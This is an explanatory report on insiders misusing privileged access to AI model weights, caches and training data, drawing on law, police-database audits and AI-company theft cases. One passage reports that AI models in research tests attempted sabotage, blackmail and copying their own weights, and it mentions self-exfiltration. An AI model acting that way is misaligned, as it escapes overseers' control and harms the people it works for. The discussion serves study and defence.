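# Insider misuse of privileged access to AI model weights and internal state

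## Weights, internal state and what counts as misusing access

Banks, hospitals and police forces have long had to give some staff access to records they could abuse, and some staff do abuse them. Companies that develop large AI models have the same problem with their models. Their employees, contractors and executives need to copy models, change them and look at what they compute in order to build and repair them. The same permissions would let a person sell a model to a rival, read a customer's private conversation or secretly alter how the model behaves.

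### Weights, checkpoints and internal state

A language model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers called weights. The program converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and predicts the next word. Training gradually adjusts the weights, over weeks or months, towards values that predict well. RAND (2024), a US research institute that studied how AI companies could protect weights from theft, uses "weights" to mean all the parameters a model learns, and estimates that a frontier model needs terabytes of storage.

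A copy of a model's weights is valuable because whoever holds it avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. RAND cites 2024 figures of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Weights are files, which a company can count, lock and monitor, but know-how is harder to keep track of. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the techniques that improve AI systems are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and that some can leak in a short conversation.

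A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. A training run produces many checkpoints, and a developer may also keep the released version, retired models and unreleased variants. Some of these variants are "helpful-only" models, which lack the safety filters of the public product. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that insiders at frontier companies may use or develop such models, and that this substantially increases the potential for misuse.

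A model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, while its internal state, meaning whatever it computes as it runs, changes. Internal state includes the activations, which are the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. Researchers study them for signs of what the model is representing at that point. It also includes the key-value cache, which stores two sets of numbers, a key and a value, at each layer for every token so far, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text before producing each new token. The cache is in effect an encoded form of the conversation, and it stays in a server's memory while the conversation lasts, and sometimes longer. Internal state also includes the output scores, or logits, which the model computes for every possible next token before it picks one.

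A stolen checkpoint harms the developer first, and then the public if the model is dangerous, whereas a copied cache may expose one customer without affecting the model.

### Read, write and run access

Read access lets a person inspect or copy weights or internal state. Write access lets a person change them. Run access only lets a person send the model input and receive its output. Delaney and colleagues set out what developers should report to regulators about their internal models. They sort permissions in much the same way, into inference (running the model), fine-tuning (training it further) and access to the weights themselves, and ask for the approximate number of people at each tier.

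Most jobs need only run access. Product engineers and support staff can work with text inputs and outputs, and RAND thinks ordinary production use needs little else. An insider can still do damage with run access to a powerful model. Delaney and colleagues list developing biological weapons and launching large-scale cyberattacks among the things an insider could attempt, without copying any files, by using an internal model.

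Researchers who fine-tune models have to change the weights, but they can do so without reading them. RAND describes an arrangement in which the researcher sends data through the model by one controlled interface and training corrections back by another. A person can also change a model indirectly, by tampering with the examples it learns from. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that the data for the later stages of training come mostly from private sources, which most outsiders cannot reach, and that an insider can study the company's data filters and craft examples to slip past them. A product's behaviour also depends on more than its weights. The unauthorised changes to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025 required no access to weights.

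Interpretability researchers, who study how a model arrives at its answers, have the widest legitimate need for read access. They want raw activations from any layer, on any input, and often want to alter an activation mid-computation to see what changes. RAND notes that popular software for this research gives its users full access to the weights. These researchers therefore typically have all three kinds of access at once, for good reasons.

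Infrastructure staff, who administer storage, encryption keys and computing clusters, have little professional interest in what a model contains, yet their permissions may reach every copy of it. A case from outside AI illustrates the risk of such access. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for San Francisco's telecommunications department, had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) includes Childs among its examples of insiders because he denied the city administrative control over parts of that network.

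Someone with one of the three kinds of access can sometimes use it to gain another. RAND gives two examples. A function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but an engineer can call it repeatedly until they have copied the whole model. A tool that runs the model and scores the result by any formula the user supplies is nominally for running and testing the model, but an engineer can choose formulas that reveal the weights. Job titles and permission labels are therefore only a rough guide to what a person could do.

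The resulting harms can be divided into breaches of confidentiality and breaches of integrity, two terms from information security. Confidentiality means that weights, training data and users' conversations stay secret from people with no right to them. Integrity means that nobody has secretly tampered with the weights, the training data or the systems that train and run the model. RAND's study covers confidentiality but not integrity. Banerjee and Aarne say that no comparable framework exists for integrity, and they think companies and governments give it too little attention.

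### What counts as misuse

Insider misuse occurs when a person who has been granted access by an organisation uses it for a purpose, or by a procedure, that the organisation had not approved. It does not require harm or malice.

This definition is narrower in one way and wider in another than the usual official one. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. The threat is that such a person will use that access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". CISA's definition covers an employee who mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor. It is less clear how the definition applies to someone who breaks a rule but harms nobody.

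The two conditions rule out several things that can look like insider misuse. A hacker who logs in with an engineer's stolen password fails the condition about granted access, even though the system may record the same actions under the same name. RAND observes that controls against insiders also hinder attackers who masquerade as them, but the defences overlap only partly. Fear of dismissal, for example, may restrain an engineer but won't deter a foreign intelligence officer. If the engineer sold the password, the engineer is an insider who misused access, and CISA calls this a collusive threat.

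Someone who accidentally deletes the wrong checkpoint while trying to follow the approved procedure has not misused their access. CISA separates accidents from negligence, where a person knows the policy and chooses to ignore it. That kind of negligence counts as misuse here because the person has knowingly stepped outside the procedure.

Engineers who carry out a bad decision are not misusing their access if the organisation made that decision properly. For example, a company's leadership might decide, on the record and through its normal approvals, to train a model that favours the company's own products, and critics may have good reason to object. The line can be hard to draw. Banerjee and Aarne write that news networks and social media platforms already enforce editorial policies, and that the distinction between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is blurred even in human organisations.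 Approval does not show that a change is acceptable, only that someone other than the person making it knew about it and took responsibility for it.

### Five hard cases

An engineer who fixes faults in a chat service misuses access by opening a stranger's conversation because it looks interesting, since the company granted the access for repairs. This is still misuse if the engineer tells nobody and the customer never finds out. Reconstructing the conversation from the key-value cache would be the same misuse as reading it in plain text.

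A researcher who takes a checkpoint home on a laptop to finish an experiment has a blameless purpose but does not follow proper procedure. RAND's recommendations keep weights on servers and off laptops from the second-lowest of its five levels of protection upwards. The researcher's conduct counts as misuse, as a spy's would, because a burglar who takes the laptop gets the model whatever the researcher intended. Pistillo and colleagues also include storing digital files at home and in a car among their well-known examples of insider conduct. Motive is a good reason to vary the punishment, but not to leave the incident out of the count.

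The definition is hardest to apply to disclosures to a regulator. An employee might find evidence that a model is dangerous, believe that management is hiding it, and give the evidence to a government agency. On a literal reading, this meets both conditions for misuse, because the company granted the access and did not approve the disclosure. But the US trade-secrets statute, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Trade Secrets* (2011), has an exception for reporting a suspected violation of law to a government body with authority over it. "Approved" is therefore best read as including what the law permits regardless of the employer's wishes. A lawful report, limited to what the regulator needs, is then not misuse. Publishing the weights to prove the same point would be misuse, because it would spread the danger that the employee set out to report. The definition does not settle disputes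 over cases in between, especially where the danger involves no violation of law.

A chief executive who tells an engineer to change a model and keep no record of it is misusing access if the organisation's rules require a record and a review of every change. Those rules bind officers too. If a chief executive's approval always counted as the organisation's approval, misuse at the top would be impossible by definition. An engineer who knowingly complies is also misusing access, though with a much better excuse. Banerjee and Aarne think executives deserve particular scrutiny because senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents for concentrated power without accountability.

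A chief executive may still be able to rewrite the rules before acting. State law partly addresses this weakness. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Delaney and colleagues explain, require frontier developers to describe how they manage certain risks and then to follow that description. The laws set no minimum standard for the plan, but a leader who secretly departs from it is at least breaking a public commitment by the company.

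The last case is an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) working under an employee's login. If the employee tells the agent to copy a checkpoint for a competitor, the employee has misused access and the agent is a tool. If the agent misreads an instruction and copies the wrong file, that is an accident, though whoever gave it such broad permissions may have been negligent. An agent that does something harmful that nobody asked for is a new kind of case.

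Pistillo and colleagues argue that organisations should treat such a model as an insider. They identify two elements of insider risk, authorised access and actions that can do damage, intentionally or not, and find both in AI models now used on classified US government networks. They report that models in research settings have attempted sabotage, blackmail and copying their own weights, but caution that behaviour in a contrived test does not necessarily carry over to real use. Perhaps more usefully, they point out that most US insider-risk rules define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", so programmes built on those rules may not cover AI models.

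Official definitions have changed only a little. Delaney and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to protect against insider threats that include sabotage and self-exfiltration by models. In the United States, CISA issued a revised insider-threat guide in September 2026 with added material on AI, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that this material covers AI used to manipulate or deceive. Rex Booth, the security chief of the software company SailPoint, goes further in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, counting AI agents and machine accounts inside a company as insiders alongside contractors and vendors.

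There is a good case for monitoring AI agents as closely as employees, but a weaker one for the claim by Pistillo and colleagues that the two risks are "functionally indistinguishable". Employers can vet people, and courts can punish them. Developers can test a model with thousands of staged temptations before giving it any access, which Pistillo and colleagues recommend and which no employer could do to a person. Delaney and colleagues separate the evidence for autonomous misbehaviour by AI from the evidence for human insiders. That seems the better practice, and it reserves the word "insider" for people. However, an agent's actions must still be traceable to someone, and if an agent shares an employee's login, it is hard to tell which of them acted.

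### Where the law draws the line

American computer-crime law is narrower than this definition. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes anyone who obtains information from a computer without authorisation or who "exceeds authorized access". Only the second phrase could apply to insiders, and the leading decision on it is the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

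In an FBI sting, an acquaintance offered Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, around $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car using valid credentials. He knew from training that department policy barred any personal use of the database. A jury convicted him, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

The Supreme Court reversed. The statute defines exceeding authorised access as using a permitted login to obtain or alter information that the user "is not entitled so to obtain or alter", and the case depended largely on the meaning of "so". The government argued that it covered any clearly communicated limit on the circumstances of access, including purpose. The majority read it as referring back to the use of the computer. Its test, which it called a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, is whether the person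 can get the information with that login. Under this clause, an employee commits a crime by taking a file from a folder that is closed to them, but not by taking one from a folder they may open, even for a forbidden purpose. The majority also noted that the 1984 version of the law mentioned the purpose of access and that Congress later removed the mention. It added that on the government's reading, an employee who checked sports scores at work against company policy could be a criminal.

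Three justices dissented (Supreme Court docket *No. 19-783*). In their view, nobody is "entitled" to information without proper grounds for obtaining it. That view is close to the definition of misuse given above, but the majority rejected it as a reading of this statute.

In a footnote, the majority declined to decide whether only technical barriers can restrict access under the Act or whether a contract or policy can too. Schneier (2021), in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, found this baffling because the Court seemed to have just decided that question. In August 2025 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and its neighbours, read the Act narrowly in *NRA Group v. Durenleau*. It held that current employees do not violate the Act by breaking workplace computer policies, absent "evidence of code-based hacking", as quoted in Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025).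 The employer objected in its *Application to Recall and Stay Mandate to Justice Alito* (2025) that the ruling contradicted the plain language of the statute. Employers still have other remedies, and the court listed breach of contract, business torts, fraud and negligence, as IPWatchdog's *Third Circuit Narrows Scope of CFAA and DTSA Claims Against Former Employees* (2025) reports.

Under these rulings, an engineer at an AI company who uses a working login to read customer conversations out of curiosity probably doesn't violate the "exceeds authorized access" clause, even if the staff handbook forbids it. The more access a company grants its insiders, the less of their conduct the clause covers.

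Trade-secret law fills part of the gap. The Economic Espionage Act applies to anyone who takes a trade secret intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021) covers copying, downloading, altering or destroying a secret without authorisation, so on its face it could apply to tampering with a checkpoint as well as stealing one. Prosecutors must prove the foreign-benefit element beyond reasonable doubt, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*. A neighbouring section on the theft of trade secrets requires no foreign beneficiary, but it is aimed at people who turn a secret to someone's economic benefit, which an engineer who plants hidden behaviour in a model for political reasons does not obviously do.

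For cases of subversion with no foreign government behind them, Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They add that, as far as they know, its application to authorised employees who subvert a model through legitimate access is legally untested. *Van Buren* does not fully settle the question, because a separate clause of the Act punishes intentional damage done without authorisation. The Act defines damage as impairing the "integrity or availability" of data, and the Supreme Court remarked that looking up a licence plate had not done so. A secret change to a model's weights looks much more like damage than a database search does. A prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that an engineer with permission to change the weights had changed them without authorisation.

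## How often authorised users misuse data in other fields

Nathan Van Buren's licence-plate search is an example of police misuse of records, the best-documented kind of insider misuse. Thousands of police staff can search a state's driver records without asking for approval, and the system logs who looked up whom. Auditors, journalists and courts have examined many of these logs, mostly in the United States.

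Reports on misuse often confuse three quantities. Confirmed misuse is the number of people or searches that someone has investigated and judged improper. Questionable use is the number that look odd in the log but remain unresolved. The true rate is the share of users who misuse their access, whether or not anyone catches them. It matters most for judging risk, but it is almost never known.

### Minnesota's driver records

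The clearest example is the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases* (2013). In fiscal year 2012, more than 11,000 law-enforcement staff used a state website to run about 3.8 million searches of driver's licence records, looking up more than 1.4 million people. The auditor counted a use as inappropriate if the user had no right to log in or no purpose permitted by law, so even a search done for work and without malice could count. This is close to the definition of insider misuse given earlier.

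The state's investigation files for that year showed that 88 people, or 0.8% of the website's users, had misused it. The auditor's staff also examined the log and found that over half of the users had looked up people who shared their name or surname, or had searched disproportionately for one sex.

The true rate was almost certainly above 0.8%. The 88 were people whom somebody had already thought worth investigating, and the two state divisions that kept the logs did little to monitor them. Ramona Dohman, the state's public safety commissioner, told legislators that the department did not itself identify misuse. According to the Minnesota Legislative Audit Commission's *Minutes* (2013), the department identified how people had used the data and asked the officer's own agency to look into it. The 88 cases also involved only the website, and in early 2012 police ran more than three times as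 many driver's licence searches through a separate set of state systems.

But "over half" is not the true rate of misuse either. An officer named Johnson in Minnesota will stop other Johnsons. Traffic and criminal work may involve many more men than women, and someone who makes only a few searches can easily have a lopsided list by chance. The minutes record that the auditor's staff had not determined whether these searches were work-related or misuse.

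The first figure is a reasonable lower bound, but the second is not an upper bound, because the auditor's filters would miss many kinds of misuse. For example, neither filter would flag an officer who once looked up a neighbour with a different surname. MPR News' *Minnesota audit finds half of cops did questionable searches* (2016) describes another suspicious pattern, in which 110 employees of 59 agencies searched for one murder victim's name a total of 158 times in a single month. The filters might miss most of these people too. Some of them were presumably working on the case, but it is hard to believe that all 59 agencies were.

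The Minnesota audit gives no way to estimate what share of misusers were caught. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* says of a newer police system that nobody can tell whether audits catch 95% of misusers or 5% without knowing how many officers misuse it. The true number is the confirmed cases divided by the share caught. If Minnesota caught 95% of its misusers, there were about 93 of them, and the true rate was still 0.8%. If it caught 5%, there were 1,760, and the rate was 16%.

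### National and Californian tallies

For *Across US, Police Officers Abuse Confidential Databases*, the Associated Press tried to count cases of misuse nationwide by requesting records from all 50 states and about three dozen of the largest police departments. It found that between 2013 and 2015, police staff who had misused databases lost their jobs, resigned or were suspended more than 325 times. Departments imposed reprimands, counselling or other lesser discipline in more than 250 instances, and unspecified discipline in over 90 more.

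This is a count of punishments, and the reporters call it "unquestionably an undercount". Some departments produced no records, and some states refused to disclose any. Florida reported about 400 violations of its driver database in 2014 and 2015 without saying what any of them were or how it had punished them. The tally may also be too high in places, because it probably includes a few people who looked up their own names, and one person may appear several times in California's records.

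The cases came to light through audits, investigations of other misconduct, and members of the public who grew suspicious. Public suspicion seems to matter a great deal. An administrator at the Illinois State Police told the reporters that if an agency's officers make 10,000 searches in a month, the state cannot know that any were improper unless someone complains.

Even a complaint may not establish whether searches were misuse. Deb Roschen, a former county commissioner in Minnesota, obtained records showing repeated searches for her and her family, sometimes at odd hours, and sued. An appeals court rejected the suit because the plaintiffs had failed to show that the searches were not permitted.

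California has better records than most states because agencies that use its police network must report misuse to the state's justice department every year. The digital-rights group EFF obtained the figures for 2023, which show a record 7,275 violations. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department reported 6,789 of these, or 93%, from a single investigation. Its staff had used the network for background checks on people seeking permits to carry concealed firearms, which the network's rules specifically forbid. The Riverside County sheriff and the Pomona police found hundreds more, and all other agencies in the state reported fewer than 300 combined.

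The sheriff's department case also shows that a count of misuse can depend heavily on whose approval matters. Its staff were apparently doing what their employer expected, and the department responded by retraining everyone. But the state had granted the access and prohibited this use, so the 6,789 violations did break the rules. They are still weak evidence of how often an individual decides to snoop.

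Figures for dismissals and suspensions are less sensitive to one large case. For 2017, EFF's *The California Attorney General's Office Says It's Finally Taking Database Abuse Seriously* gives 143 violations, which led to 18 suspensions, 13 resignations and nine dismissals. In 2023 there were about 50 times as many violations, yet agencies reported 24 suspensions, six resignations and nine dismissals. These actions total 40 for 2017 and 39 for 2023. Serious individual misconduct, or at least the amount that agencies noticed and punished, seems to have hardly changed.

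Misuse as a share of searches is even less informative. Californian officials use the network about 2.8 million times a day, so the 143 violations in 2017 come to roughly one in seven million searches. That rate counts only violations that agencies caught and chose to report, so it doesn't measure the chance that a given search was improper. Reporting was also poor for years. Only 704 agencies, about 53% of the total, filed the required disclosures in 2017, and the share rose to 98% the next year only after a crackdown by the attorney general.

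### Licence-plate readers in 2025 and 2026

The most recent evidence comes from automatic licence-plate readers, roadside cameras that record passing cars in a database police can search. Flock Safety, the best-known US supplier, has more than 120,000 cameras and about 140,000 active users. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) identified at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of misusing plate readers or charged with doing so, 46 of them on Flock's system. In 26 of the cases, the officer had allegedly spied on a wife, a girlfriend, a former partner, a former partner's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet.

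David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Flock, called the number infinitesimally small and the matter "truly a nonissue". The 46 cases among 140,000 users amount to about one user in 3,000, but they include only confirmed or formally alleged misuse, and some experts told the Post that many departments never review their logs. Los Angeles police policy requires periodic audits of access to plate-reader data. *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, found that the department's audit division had issued one report, in 2022. The review recommends annual audits.

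The sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, did review its log. WSB-TV's *Deputy suspected of misusing Flock resigns, 7th departure from same sheriff's office* (2026) reports that internal investigators examined 758 searches and flagged 85 as anomalous or suspicious. Three employees lost their jobs and four resigned. At the time, 124 people in the office had access, so the confirmed rate was about one in 20. (It is slightly lower if the count covers only people who used their own logins. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Another Hall County sheriff's deputy resigns over Flock access; 7 cases total* (2026), one of the seven resigned after asking another deputy to run searches on acquaintances.)

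That is more than a hundred times the national figure, for the same product in the same year. Part of the gap must come from selection, because an audit that finds seven offenders in an unusually bad office makes the news. In McDonough, another Georgia town, the audit software flagged 32 searches over seven months. WSB-TV reports that the police department judged all of them legitimate, but the department was reviewing its own officers. Most of the gap probably reflects how thoroughly anyone checked for misuse, but the published figures are too incomplete to prove it.

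Small audits can give false reassurance. In *Biannual Flock Audit* (Goin, 2026), a police sergeant in Lincoln, California, reports checking 15 randomly chosen searches and finding a legitimate purpose for each. If 18% of all searches had been improper, a random sample of 15 would still have contained no improper ones about one time in 20. A check of that size can rule out widespread misuse, but it would usually miss a single officer tracking a former partner.

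Recorded misuse rose quickly during 2026, at least partly because detection improved. In April Flock introduced an optional tool that scans for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for the same vehicle. Five former officers in Albany, Georgia, faced charges in July after an internal audit, according to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation (2026). Savannah's police department dismissed six employees in August after the audit software identified potential misuse. "The safeguards worked," said the city's mayor, as quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Tool for tracking Flock camera access leads to more police abuse allegations* (2026), although they detected the misuse only after it had happened. Just over a third of customers had adopted the tool, according to Flock Safety's *Flock guardrails address LPR privacy concerns and police transparency*, and the company promises to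 make it compulsory for police by the end of the year.

The longest public list is the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), kept by a civil-liberties law firm, which had reached 279 incidents by December. It includes misread plates and wrongful stops, so it is more useful for showing how cases surface than for counting insider misuse. Audits exposed many of the cases, but colleagues reported an intelligence investigator in Virginia, and journalists who noticed odd patterns in published logs exposed a Florida deputy accused of searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. In the best-known Georgia case, which the Post investigated, a police chief texted his former girlfriend that he had looked up her car, and claimed to have done it once. She later found on a public website that he had searched for her and her daughter about 600 times, but he died before his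 trial.

A few people can dominate any count of searches. The Institute for Justice lists a deputy in Indiana who faces charges over more than 6,000 searches and a Texas officer accused of more than 10,000. *Police employee misuses Police database* (2025), a report by New Zealand's police watchdog, the IPCA, describes an employee who made 333 probably illegitimate searches in 15 months. She made the first search within five days of starting work and had no evident link to the people she looked up. She said she was training herself, and admitted that she later carried on out of curiosity.

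The reasons users give for their searches are a less reliable guide to misuse than one might hope. Officers in Austin, Texas, at times gave no clearly documented reason for one in five searches during a trial period, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Emails reveal improper use by APD of license plate reader program*. The Institute for Justice found that three entries ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") were the reasons given for nearly a third of 230,000 searches in Norfolk, Virginia, and that one officer had repeatedly typed "la la la la". Most of those searches may have been proper police work. Misuse can also be well documented. The Salt Lake City broadcaster KSL reports that a Utah detective entered the number of a closed case to look up the estranged husband of a woman he was seeing.

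### Hospitals

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) cites an earlier analysis in which employees' unauthorised access caused about a quarter of breaches of protected health information. Because this is a share of breaches, it doesn't show how many employees misuse their access. A hospital that blocked nearly all outside attacks could have a high share even if very few of its employees looked at records without authorisation.

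Between January and July 2018, monitoring software at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 clinical staff for opening patient records without permission. Reviewers later confirmed that in every case the access was neither work-related nor authorised by the patient. The centre was testing whether warning emails prevent repeat offences. The paper reporting these cases doesn't give the size of the workforce, so we can't calculate a rate from it.

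Unlike in Minnesota, nearly all the questionable use here was confirmed as misuse. How much misuse an organisation can confirm depends heavily on whether it has a record of who needed the data. A hospital usually knows which staff are treating which patient, and software can compare each access with that list, but police have no equivalent. The head of Delaware's criminal justice information system told the Associated Press that no system could stop an officer looking up an ex-wife's new boyfriend, because the boyfriend might one day have dealings with the police.

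### Intelligence agencies and technology companies

Some staff at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, have spied on people they knew, even though the agency vets its staff far more thoroughly than a police department does. In September 2013 its inspector general, George Ellard, wrote to Senator Charles Grassley that there had been 12 substantiated instances of intentional misuse of the agency's interception powers since the start of 2003. Most involved partners, former partners or other personal interests. On his first day with access, one member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. He later said he had wanted to practise on the system.

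An audit caught that case, but several of the others came to light when the person confessed during a polygraph interview or shortly before one. Another surfaced when a foreign woman told a US government employee that she thought her lover was listening to her calls. He had been monitoring women's telephone numbers for about five years. A dozen cases in a decade is very few for a large agency, but it is hard to be confident that the count is nearly complete when so many of them depended on a confession.

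Technology companies publish less about misuse. Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, reporters at the *New York Times*, wrote in their 2021 book *An Ugly Truth* that Facebook dismissed 52 employees between January 2014 and August 2015 for abusing their access to user data, many of them men looking up women. Facebook had about 9,200 employees at the end of 2014, so it dismissed roughly 0.3% of its staff a year for such abuse, the same order of magnitude as Minnesota's confirmed rate. The public learned of the dismissals from the book, six years later. In 2018, Facebook dismissed a security engineer after an outside consultant publicised messages in which the engineer had boasted to a woman on a dating app of being a professional stalker.

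Google confirmed in 2010 that it had dismissed an engineer, David Barksdale, for breaking its privacy rules. The news site Gawker had reported that he read teenagers' messages and call records, and that people who knew the teenagers had complained. According to a leaked internal document that the technology site Motherboard published in 2021, Google dismissed 18 employees for misusing data or tools in 2018, 26 in 2019 and 36 in 2020. Most of the 2020 allegations concerned passing confidential company information to outsiders rather than spying on users.

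The most serious case at a company is Twitter's. In August 2022 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ahmad Abouammo, who had managed Twitter's Middle East media partnerships, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors showed that he had looked up private details of accounts critical of the Saudi government and had received a luxury watch and six-figure payments. They also charged an engineer, who left for Saudi Arabia before they could arrest him, with looking up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. Twitter does not appear to have discovered the misuse itself. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned the company about the engineer in late 2015.

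### Espionage by people with security clearances

Selling secrets to a foreign government is far rarer than snooping. Katherine Herbig, who studied the subject for a US Defense Department research centre, counted 209 Americans publicly known to have committed or attempted espionage between 1947 and 2015, about three a year. Some 4.2 million people held US security clearances in 2015, which would put the rate at a little under one case per million clearance holders per year. This estimate is rough, because some of the 209 had no clearance and the number of clearance holders has varied a lot over the decades.

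Minnesota's confirmed rate of 0.8% a year is 8,000 per million, so the rates differ by a factor of about 10,000. Screening, heavy prison sentences and the difficulty of finding a buyer could all contribute to the gap. Concealment could too, since a spy has stronger reasons to hide than a patrol officer and often has a foreign service's help. The FBI agent Robert Hanssen sold secrets to Moscow on and off for more than 20 years. He searched the bureau's case database for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. A file bought from a Russian source finally identified him.

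## Recorded insider cases at AI companies

No leading AI developer appears to publish a count of its own insider misuse, so the industry has no equivalent of Minnesota's audit. About a dozen individual cases have become public because prosecutors brought charges, companies sued, somebody posted a model online, or users noticed a chatbot behaving strangely. Cases that surface in these ways can't be used to estimate how often misuse occurs, but they show what insiders have gone after and how their employers found out.

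The strength of the evidence varies widely. Only the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, has gone before a jury. For the others, the public evidence is a prosecutor's complaint, one side's court filings or a company's statement about itself.

### Documents

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's summary of the indictment, the job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform and the AI models that ran on it.

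The former Google engineer took documents rather than models. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes trial evidence that he copied more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's custom AI chips, a network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine for training large models. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), prosecutors said he copied the material into Apple's Notes app and then uploaded it as PDFs. Prosecutors classed 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

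Google caught him because he pitched his own start-up to investors on a stage in Beijing in November 2023, as The Wire China (2026) recounts. When Google heard about the pitch, it locked him out of its network. According to the 2024 indictment, it then searched his past network activity and found the uploads, the earliest of which was 19 months old. Google had therefore had a record of the main theft all along but apparently hadn't examined it. A few weeks before the search, it had questioned him about a separate upload, and he had signed a statement that he had deleted any company information in his possession. Prosecutors also said that he had a former intern swipe his badge at Google's offices while he was in China.

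Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not protected the documents well enough for them to count as trade secrets. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. The jury rejected the argument, but if the figure is right, Ding did not need special privileges to take many of the documents.

On 29 January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but put off deciding whether prosecutors had proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he ruled that they had not, and acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction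 for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

After the verdict, the Justice Department announced that Ding intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. The judge later saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Courts have found that Ding stole trade secrets while building a business in China, but not that he committed economic espionage.

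On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and just under $190,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

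Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him.

The allegations against Xuechen Li have not been tested in court to the same extent. Li was an early engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and helped develop and train its chatbot, Grok. In a suit filed in August 2025, xAI alleged that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system in July, shortly before he resigned to join OpenAI, and that he renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. xAI said that it discovered the copying in August through a review of its security logs, and that Li then admitted in writing to taking files. In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from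 working on generative AI at OpenAI to prevent harm while the case went on. She did not find that the allegations were true.

xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching several employees to obtain secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026, with permission to amend it, because it described misconduct by former xAI staff but none by OpenAI itself. If xAI's account of Li is right, its log review worked much faster than Google's did, taking weeks rather than a year and a half. It still came after the files had left.

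In October 2026, OpenAI alleged that an unnamed employee, who had joined from Apple and stayed six months, sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts, some of them just after midnight on his last day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* that OpenAI also accuses him of presenting OpenAI's plans to Apple's senior leaders. Apple denies the claims and says it found no OpenAI files on its servers.

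Apple had sued OpenAI in July, alleging conversely that former Apple staff took hardware secrets to OpenAI. OpenAI disputes Apple's account but has agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues. The case will probably go to trial in October 2027. Both sets of allegations concern consumer hardware, so they are more relevant to the movement of staff between rivals than to model security.

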